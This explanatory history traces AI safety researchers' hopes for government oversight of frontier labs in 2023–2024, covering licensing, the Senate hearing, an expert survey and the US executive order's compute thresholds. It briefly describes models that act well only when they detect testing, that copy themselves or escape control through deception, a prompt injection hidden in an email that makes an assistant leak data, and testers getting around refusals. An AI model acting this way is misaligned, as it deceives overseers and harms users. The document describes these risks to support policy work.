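# What AI safety researchers expected governments to do about frontier labs in 2023 and 2024

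## The labs, the researchers and the four things they wanted from governments

Between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, many people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe came to hope that governments would restrain the companies building it. The attention that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had brought the subject to politicians who had rarely discussed it. Researchers wanted four things from governments: to make companies report what they were training, to have outsiders test models before release, to license the most capable models and, later, to agree on limits with other states.

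A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. In 2023 the main frontier labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The term is deliberately relative. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. Some writers also included danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".

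The term "safety researcher" loosely covers technical staff who study how models behave and how to control them, and governance staff who study laws, company policies and treaties. They work at the labs, at universities, at research centres such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The field was small and closely connected. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, several universities and a few nonprofits, including the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off.

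Researchers never held one view of what governments should do. Anderljung and colleagues wanted supervised development, and warned regulators against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier research. MIRI's staff disagreed about what to do. In its January 2024 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart dissented, saying she expected more over the next one to three years from influencing decision makers at the labs than from regulation.

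### Alignment, and why competition matters

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its designers intend, even once it is more capable than they are. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, then reward some of its answers and penalise others, rather than writing its goals in code. They cannot fully predict the abilities and habits this produces. Rewarding answers that look right, for instance, can produce a model that gives convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish the harm a model could do from its inclination to do it. Inclination is harder to test, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Shevlane and colleagues list this ability, "situational awareness", among the dangerous ones.

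Suppose a lab needs five years to build an AI system that outperforms its own scientists, and seven to be confident of controlling it. If the lab waited the extra two years, its rivals would release first and take the customers and investment, and one of them might build the dangerous system anyway. Every lab can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited. A rule that binds all the labs at once would let each one wait without losing ground to the others, which was the main reason researchers wanted governments to act.

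A law that buys time for alignment research appeals most to people who doubt the problem will be solved in time without one. Someone who expects ordinary product development to solve alignment along the way has little need of such a law. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, had grown pessimistic that technical research would succeed at all unless policy bought the field more time.

A national law also doesn't cover labs in other countries. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, describes the standard objection that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, and give reckless ones the lead. She replies that nobody gains by building a machine that destroys its owner too. On this view, the race continues only where competitors misjudge the danger or expect the harm to come later. She may be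 right, but the pessimists expected competitors to misjudge the danger, which explains why some of them thought national rules would not be enough.

### Four measures of rising strength

The four measures form a scale, according to how much power each gives the state.

- Mandatory reporting: the state knows. A developer has a legal duty to tell the government about large training runs and the results of safety tests.
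- Pre-deployment testing: the state checks. A government body or other outsider examines a model before its release, so that officials need not rely on the company's own account.
- Licensing: the state can refuse. A developer may not train or release certain models without a government permit, which officials can deny or withdraw.
- International limits: states bind each other. Governments sign binding agreements on who may train what, with some way of checking compliance.

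Each measure depends on the ones before it. Officials cannot test a model they don't know about, and they would struggle to justify a refusal without test results. A treaty requires governments that can enforce its terms at home. The scale ranks powers, though, without accounting for how binding a particular version is. A voluntary test, for example, restrains a company less than a reporting duty backed by penalties.

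Proposals at the time usually combined several steps. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for standards, registration and reporting, and mechanisms to make companies comply. In its summary, GovAI said self-regulation would probably not be enough without government, and named licensing as one possible way to secure compliance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, made seven recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause* in April 2023. They included mandatory third-party audits, capable national agencies and control of access to computing power. They also included liability for harm, which falls outside the scale because it works through the courts after the event.

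Experts broadly agreed on good practice for labs. GovAI surveyed people from labs, academia and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits. Lab employees agreed more strongly, on average, than other respondents. But the questions were about what labs should do, and respondents who supported a practice may not have wanted governments to require it.

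### Training compute and dangerous-capability evaluations

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before they exist. The usual criterion was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. It gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run.

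The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, about what 10,000 A100s would perform in a year at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the gap between the two thresholds amounted to only about twenty months of growth.

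Compute is a practical legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so the burden falls on the richest firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year.

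Training compute is a crude measure of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts past gains from better algorithms at two to six times a year, on top of the growth in compute. If the gain is threefold each year, then after two years a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with a ninth of the operations, and a fixed threshold will miss the new model. Work done after the main training run can also add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention, and closer examination should determine what protections it needs.

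That examination would rely largely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by copying itself to other computers. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities to look for, from cyberattack and manipulation to building new AI systems. Another was self-proliferation, in which a model might break out of the computer it runs on, earn money online, and use it to rent more machines and run further AI systems there. By "extreme" harm they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

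Their working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This assumption lets a developer or regulator act without first determining what the model is inclined to do, which is harder. They wanted models tested for dangerous abilities before and during training and again before release, with delays if the results were worrying. They thought that in a mature system a regulator or outside auditor might have to approve a risky training run. They conceded that tests before release could not anticipate everything a model would do in the world.

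This method of evaluation has lasted better than many of the policies built on it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer through typed commands, describes such evaluations as central to understanding catastrophic risk. It also cites work in which 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves.

### How little governments figured before 2023

Before ChatGPT, most plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe gave governments little or no role. The hope was that researchers would solve alignment and that whoever built the first very powerful system would use the solution. Grace wrote on 22 December 2022 that strategies for actively slowing AI had "historically been dismissed and ignored" among people worried about extinction, but called this one person's impression and acknowledged that people had discussed versions of the idea under other names. Grace complained that people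 who would happily try to design a safe machine capable of taking over the world thought it absurd to try to coordinate a large number of humans.

MIRI's history supports Grace's account. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and it turned to alignment around 2003. By December 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research push had largely failed, but they still did not turn to governments. MIRI explained in its strategy update that it had until recently placed much more hope in some technical route because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult. Others did work on AI policy, which the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded since about 2015, but they agreed on very little about which policies would help.

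One reason was doubt that states were competent, and this doubt was not only ideological. A decade earlier, MIRI had asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that the 2008 financial crisis gave some small reason for concern. The crash hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee it or coordinate against it. Senior officials had dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick also thought that leaders had made many poor decisions around the Cuban missile crisis, though they had every personal reason to avoid a nuclear war. The response to ozone depletion was possibly a counterexample, since action was surprisingly quick. MIRI said it could draw no confident conclusion from these shallow studies of a handful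 of cases.

*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* discusses interviews from 2023 and early 2024 in which three people said the movement had underrated public opinion and policy. One partly blamed a general mistrust of governments among "rationalists", the online community where much early thinking about AI risk took place.

Others were reluctant to argue for slower progress. Grace describes something close to a taboo, because doing so felt like betraying friends at the labs, whose goodwill might one day decide whether a company took safety seriously. Some also feared that publicity could attract new competitors. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* defends the early technical focus on such grounds, arguing that the first researchers had little political talent and might have caused more episodes like the Puerto Rico conference, which the commenter says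 led to OpenAI. The commenter is writing in hindsight, but the argument fits what Grace heard in 2022.

Expected timelines also mattered, though the evidence for this is more indirect. A campaign for legislation looks premature if advanced AI is several decades off, and Grace had heard people argue that regulators could not understand a technology that did not yet exist. By late 2023 MIRI no longer thought a wait of thirty years or more was likely, and a poll of most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had long expected the decisive jump in capability to take weeks or hours. This older view also left governments little to do, since no legislature moves that fast.

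Grace replied that societies restrain valuable technologies quite often. US regulators kept researchers from running human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and countries have mostly refrained from human cloning without a treaty requiring it. Grace suspected that people habitually treated regulation as worthless unless it would stop every dangerous project. That criticism is fair, but the examples are better evidence that restraint happens than that it would hold for a technology that rival powers saw as the key to military strength.

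Opinion was already shifting when Grace wrote. A widely read post on the forum LessWrong about containing AI development dates from April 2022, according to the site's page on *Slowing Down AI*. The larger change came from outside the field in 2023. MIRI had not expected politicians or the public to listen, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was surprised to find himself at a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability of doom.

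### Main events, March 2023 to December 2024

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking labs to pause the training of stronger models for six months.
- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky calls in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee.
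- 30 May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement ranking extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues publish their proposal for regulating frontier models.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities.
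- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes reporting duties for the largest training runs.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as the UK and the US announce safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI.
- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in California.
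- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow later.
- 29 August 2024: The US safety institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to new models before release.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump, who has promised to repeal Biden's order, wins the US presidential election.
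- 20–21 November 2024: An international network of safety institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
- 2 December 2024: MIRI tells its supporters that its new focus is informing policymakers and the public.

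## Spring and summer 2023: the proposal to license frontier models

At the start of 2023, few American politicians had considered making AI companies get a government permit before training a model. But in a January 2022 US poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52 per cent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In an April survey, support was 70 per cent. By September 2023, two senators had made licensing the first item in their plan for AI legislation.

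The best-known appeals of that spring drew attention to the danger but did not propose licensing or specify what a law should say. The signatories of the March letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to the six-month pause. Such a pause would end on a set date and leave no permanent regulator in place. The extinction statement of 30 May was a single sentence that named no policy.

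Luke Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April. He worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, though he wrote that the opinions were his own. Two of his ideas were to require companies to get a licence to assemble a large number of advanced chips and another to develop a frontier model. The first licence makes the second enforceable, since a government that doesn't know where the chips are can't tell whether someone is training a model in secret. Muehlhauser thought licensing models would let officials see who was building what and give them some control over how the models spread. He expected security rules to be hard to apply without it.

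His other ideas would also have involved the state deeply in AI development. He wanted security features built into chips and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency. Developers would face export controls on their models, and would have to protect them strictly against theft and put them through safety tests that included an independent auditor. The government would fund research on alignment and computer security. He also suggested incident reporting, clearer liability for harm, and an antitrust exemption so that labs could cooperate on safety.

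Muehlhauser thought the United States generally over-regulated, but he made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He wrote that none of the ideas on his list had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. To his knowledge, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to put it into law immediately. He cared more about being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later, than about slowing it in 2023.

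### The Senate hearing of 16 May

A month later, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested to Congress that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked whether Altman's tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham wanted an agency that could also take the licence away, and Altman agreed.

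Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any product reached a hundred million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and saw no need for a new agency. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

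Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he did not want one for the abilities of existing models, but that it would be needed as companies approached artificial general intelligence. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him what the law should cover, he said training compute would be the easiest measure but that he would prefer a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also said smaller companies and open-source developers should face lighter rules.

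Senators received the proposal warmly. Dick Durbin said he could not remember when companies had last pleaded with senators to regulate them, The Decoder reported. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Durbin, Graham and at least two other senators supported a federal AI agency. Agreeing in principle was easy, however, because nobody at the hearing had to say how an official would decide that a model was too dangerous to license. That same week, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* concluded that the licensing proposal was not ready.

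### What Anderljung and colleagues proposed

The July white paper by Anderljung and colleagues was the most thorough attempt to work out the details. Many existing and proposed AI rules applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would miss some of the worst risks, and gave three reasons.

"Frontier AI Regulation" called the first problem the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though others disputed that the jumps were real. Abilities can also grow after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a model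 with a calculator or a search engine can do things that it can't do alone. Tests at the time of release would therefore miss some of what a model could eventually do.

The next problem was deployment safety. Developers could not reliably specify what they wanted a model to do, and users kept finding ways around the restrictions developers trained into it. For instance, an attacker could hide instructions in an email to make an AI assistant reading it send out its owner's private data. Many abilities can also be used for both good and harm. A model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda, and the developer often can't see which it is being used for.

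The proliferation problem is that models spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites against Meta's terms. Rival developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. Thieves might also take a model before its release, and a rule that applied only at release would then come too late.

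Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover a model's development as well as its release and later changes. They proposed three building blocks. First, experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep updating them. Second, regulators would learn what the labs were doing through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third was a way to make companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certificates, to a supervisory authority that could fine companies or bar them from the market, to licences.

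The proposed standards had four main parts. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the results, with enough time and access to do so. The assessed risk would determine whether and how the developer could release the model. After release, the developer would keep watching for new dangers, perhaps with a lighter assessment every three months. For frontier models in particular, the proposal also suggested avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, and predicting a model's abilities from smaller versions before training it.

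"Frontier AI Regulation" was less committed to licensing than its reputation suggests. It said a licence was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It also said that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In their summary of the paper for GovAI, Anderljung and colleagues listed as an open question whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now".

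### One model, from application to refusal

The parts of the proposal are easier to judge together in a hypothetical example. Suppose a lab plans to train a general-purpose assistant called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations, in a country that requires a licence for any training run above 10^26. Most of the steps in this example come from Anderljung and colleagues.

1. The lab applies for a development licence. It explains how it will protect Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. It also submits a risk assessment, with predictions based on smaller models. The company renting out the chips checks for the licence before the run begins.
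2. The regulator approves the run on condition that the lab tests Heron partway through. Those tests show unexpected skill in biology, so the regulator orders more frequent ones.
3. Training ends, and the lab applies for a second licence to release the model. Outside testers find that Heron can design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture without human help.
4. The lab trains Heron to refuse such requests and limits access to customers whose identity it has checked. The testers get around the refusals within days, using an ordinary customer's account.
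5. The regulator refuses the licence. The lab must keep the weights secure and may not offer Heron to anyone. It should consider deleting the model, and may need permission for further experiments.

After a less alarming result, the lab might still release Heron with strict safeguards, provided that they worked. For example, the model might be able to help develop vaccines but also to predict which pathogens would escape them. The regulator would have a harder decision if the testers found no danger but could not rule one out. Anderljung and colleagues suggested allowing release in such cases, with careful monitoring for perhaps twelve months and limits on who could receive the weights. That leaves some risk with the public, and it shows how much licensing depends on the quality of the tests.

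A release licence alone might be too weak, because a thief could take Heron while the second application was pending, or the lab could use it internally for months without releasing it. There were precedents for control at the earlier stage. In the United States, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

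A lab that was refused a license could move abroad. Anderljung and colleagues thought a country could make this less tempting by applying its rules to any model its residents could use, wherever the developer was based. A lab that moved to avoid the rules would then lose those customers. This works for a large market like the United States but less well for a small one, and it doesn't deter a developer that wants the model for its own use.

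### The complaint that it asked too little

The paper disappointed some readers who feared extinction. One critic called its support for licensing half-hearted and objected that it never said when a developer should have to stop a training run. The critic singled out a passage on severe penalties, which gave the example of a company that repeatedly released harmful models while ignoring a regulator's explicit instructions. The critic argued that if one violation could kill everyone, a government has to prevent the first one, and fines or public shaming afterwards are no use.

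Two authors replied, each speaking for himself. One thought something like licences or advance approval would be necessary, ideally for the riskiest training runs as well as for releases. But he thought the paper was valuable mainly for getting people from many organisations to argue publicly for regulation, and he accepted that having so many co-authors would weaken its recommendations. He also worried that if industry loudly demanded strict rules, this would backfire because people would suspect a hidden motive. The other said that no regulator achieves perfect compliance, and that the aim was to have a normal regulatory process running before models became capable enough to kill everyone.

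The reply explains the paper's caution well enough. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a note on the first page says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Their joint statement was useful evidence that regulation had support inside the industry, but much weaker evidence that the industry would accept a regulator with the power to refuse permission, because they had avoided taking a position on that. The critic's objection still holds for the most dangerous models, since changing a process built around penalties into one built around prevention would require a further law.

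### What 51 experts agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey that measured agreement among experts about what labs should do. GovAI invited 92 experts to respond between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 did (55.4 per cent). The survey contained 50 statements, 20 of them optional, with answers on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement. Support was below that average for registering large training runs with a state body and for notifying such a body before a release.

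| What labs should do | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 96.1% | 2.0% |
| Assess risks before training | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 3.9% |
| Release powerful models openly only if they can show it is safe | 84.3% | 13.7% |
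| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 9.8% |
| Notify a state body before releasing powerful models | 72.5% | 9.8% |

These are still large majorities. Lab staff were the most enthusiastic group overall, but on notifying a state body they gave an average score of 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people from civil society. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The survey had no statement about licensing, so it can't show whether these experts wanted it.

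The survey has other weaknesses, several of which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the experts themselves and probably favoured people they knew, and those who cared most may have been most likely to answer. They also suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement, because it is easier to support audits in general than a particular audit with a cost and a deadline. *New Survey* lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be identified, including Muehlhauser and seven co-authors of the July white paper. Schuett and Anderljung, who helped run the survey, were also co-authors of the white paper. The survey is good evidence of what this small circle believed in May 2023, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

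### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies an agency oversees come to control it, or at least to shape its rules in their own favour. Critics made this charge within days of Altman's testimony. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the proposal "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". The group, which campaigns for free markets, argued that the cost of compliance would keep out competitors and help China catch up.

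A licence could protect established labs in two ways. First, applying would be expensive, and a firm with hundreds of lawyers could handle an application more easily than a new firm could. Second, few people outside the labs understood frontier models, so an agency would have to hire from the labs or rely on their advice. Hendrix records, for example, that when Kennedy asked Altman at the Senate hearing whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman said he loved his current job, and OpenAI offered to recommend other people.

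Supporters of licensing had an answer to the first problem. Anderljung and colleagues expected new frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing, so the rules would reach only a handful of rich companies. The government could also subsidise smaller applicants. This approach protects a start-up building an app, but does less for a company trying to become the fourth or fifth frontier lab, the competitor an established lab would most like to keep out.

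Anderljung and colleagues were less confident about expertise. They suggested waiting periods before officials could move to the companies they had regulated, rotation of staff within the agency, and advice from people with no stake in the industry. They listed regulatory capture among the unresolved risks of their proposal, along with the concentration of power in licensed companies and the abuse of licensing by a corrupt or authoritarian government. Capture is a real drawback of licensing, but it isn't a decisive argument against it. Drug and aviation regulators face the same pressure, and few people conclude that medicines and airliners should go without approval.

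Altman's motives are hard to establish. By May 2025, two years after calling for a licensing agency, he was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes him and three other executives as urging a hands-off approach. If he had wanted a licence mainly to shut out rivals, he would have had good reason to keep asking for one. But his change of position is also what one would expect if making the offer carried little risk for him in 2023, when Congress was unlikely to act on it soon.

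### The charge of harm to open models

Open models are models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers without a lab's budget use them to study how AI works, and small companies build products on them. A licensing regime threatens open models because a regulator may want to be able to withdraw a model if new dangers appear, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If a model is risky enough that its licence requires this option, its developer can't release it openly and keep the licence.

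Anderljung and colleagues replied that open release was often a public good and that they wanted caution only with frontier models. They compared this caution to the computer security practice of keeping a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a software company can usually fix a flaw in weeks, and nobody could say how long developers would need to make a dangerous model safe to release.

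The paper also raised a problem that supports the critics. Someone could download an open model from just below the compute threshold and train it further until it crossed the line. The paper suggested that one remedy might be minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, some rules would then apply to open models trained with as few as 10^24. The promise to leave smaller open models alone was therefore less secure than it sounded, even if the extra rules were light. The argument for restricting a model's open release is strongest when tests have found a specific and serious danger, and size alone is a weak reason.

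### From the Senate framework to the present

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts: licences administered by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that the oversight body could audit companies applying for a licence.

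The senators wanted to license more kinds of models than the researchers had proposed. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes their proposal, which covered advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Altman had told the same subcommittee that existing models did not need licences, and Anderljung and colleagues had warned against licensing them. By covering facial recognition, the senators also combined two reasons for requiring a licence, the power of a model and the sensitivity of its use. That may have broadened the framework's appeal, but it made the agency's task much larger.

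Toner and Fist ran a series of workshops over the summer for CSET and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with participants from academia, civil society and industry. They came away thinking that a licence to train frontier models would be difficult to implement at that point because good practice for managing the risks was immature and agencies lacked expertise. They also thought heavy rules might push developers to build systems that fell outside the definition of a frontier model. They recommended starting with a registry through which companies would tell the government about their models. The office running it could grow into a stronger regulator if one proved necessary.

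In October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent scientists took a firmer position in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked governments to require frontier model registration and incident reporting, monitor supercomputer use, and obtain access to models before release. They said governments must also be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, such as those that could escape human control, and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared. They wanted licensing powers ready for a later danger, which is close to what Altman had described in May and Muehlhauser had wanted in April.

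The framework did not advance. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. A year after the announcement, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed but not enacted.

As of December 2026, no country appears to require a government licence to train a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify regulators and assess risks, but not to get a permit before training. China comes closest. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Those checks mostly concern political content and do not apply to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

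## October 2023: mandatory reporting under the US executive order

President Biden introduced mandatory reporting, the mildest of the four measures, while senators were still discussing licences. He did it without waiting for Congress, by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order runs to nearly 20,000 words, most of them instructions to federal agencies to write reports and guidelines on subjects from immigration to health care. But Section 4.2 placed duties on private companies, which executive orders don't usually do, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order*.

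### What developers had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can meet the needs of national defence. Scientific American associated the Act mostly with wartime, but the government had also used it early in the COVID pandemic to increase the supply of masks.

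The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were useful for many purposes, and could perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Alignment researchers worried most about the last of these. A model still met the definition if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

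Until Commerce could write something better, the order used numerical thresholds. Reporting applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster of closely connected machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of that size would need about 320,000 A100 chips and, at full rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Its owner had to report its location and computing power, even before training anything on it. A developer with a tenth as many chips could reach 10^26 operations in about four months, so the cluster rule alone would have missed many large training runs.

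Developers of covered models had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events, or replicate itself.

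Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers for very large training runs. Otherwise a foreign lab could have trained a frontier model on American machines without the government knowing.

The order set no safety standard for models and gave no official the power to delay or forbid a training run or a release. The White House's fact sheet still promised that the measures would ensure models were safe before companies released them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more accurate in *On the Executive Order*. He wrote that a company training a model above the threshold had to report it and its safety precautions, "but can do what you want".

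Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests. A commenter on *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz's companion post, asked what would happen if someone uploaded a foreign model to Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The commenter supposed that the site could comply by reporting "we have done no tests whatsoever". Mowshowitz worried that having to disclose results might discourage testing, though he also thought a company with nothing to disclose would look bad. The prospect of looking bad would encourage companies to test only if officials read the reports and asked questions.

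### Calculating whether a model had to be reported

The standard approximation for training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

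Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations. This is 38 per cent of the threshold, so the developer did not have to report it. The same model would have exceeded the threshold if the developer had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Report? |
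|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Larger general model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

How a developer counts operations can change whether a model appears to be exempt from reporting. Commerce later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A developer who counted the pair as one would get 6 × 10^25 for the trillion-parameter model and wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

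The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because some specialised tools could in theory do serious harm with relatively few parameters, as a speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* pointed out.

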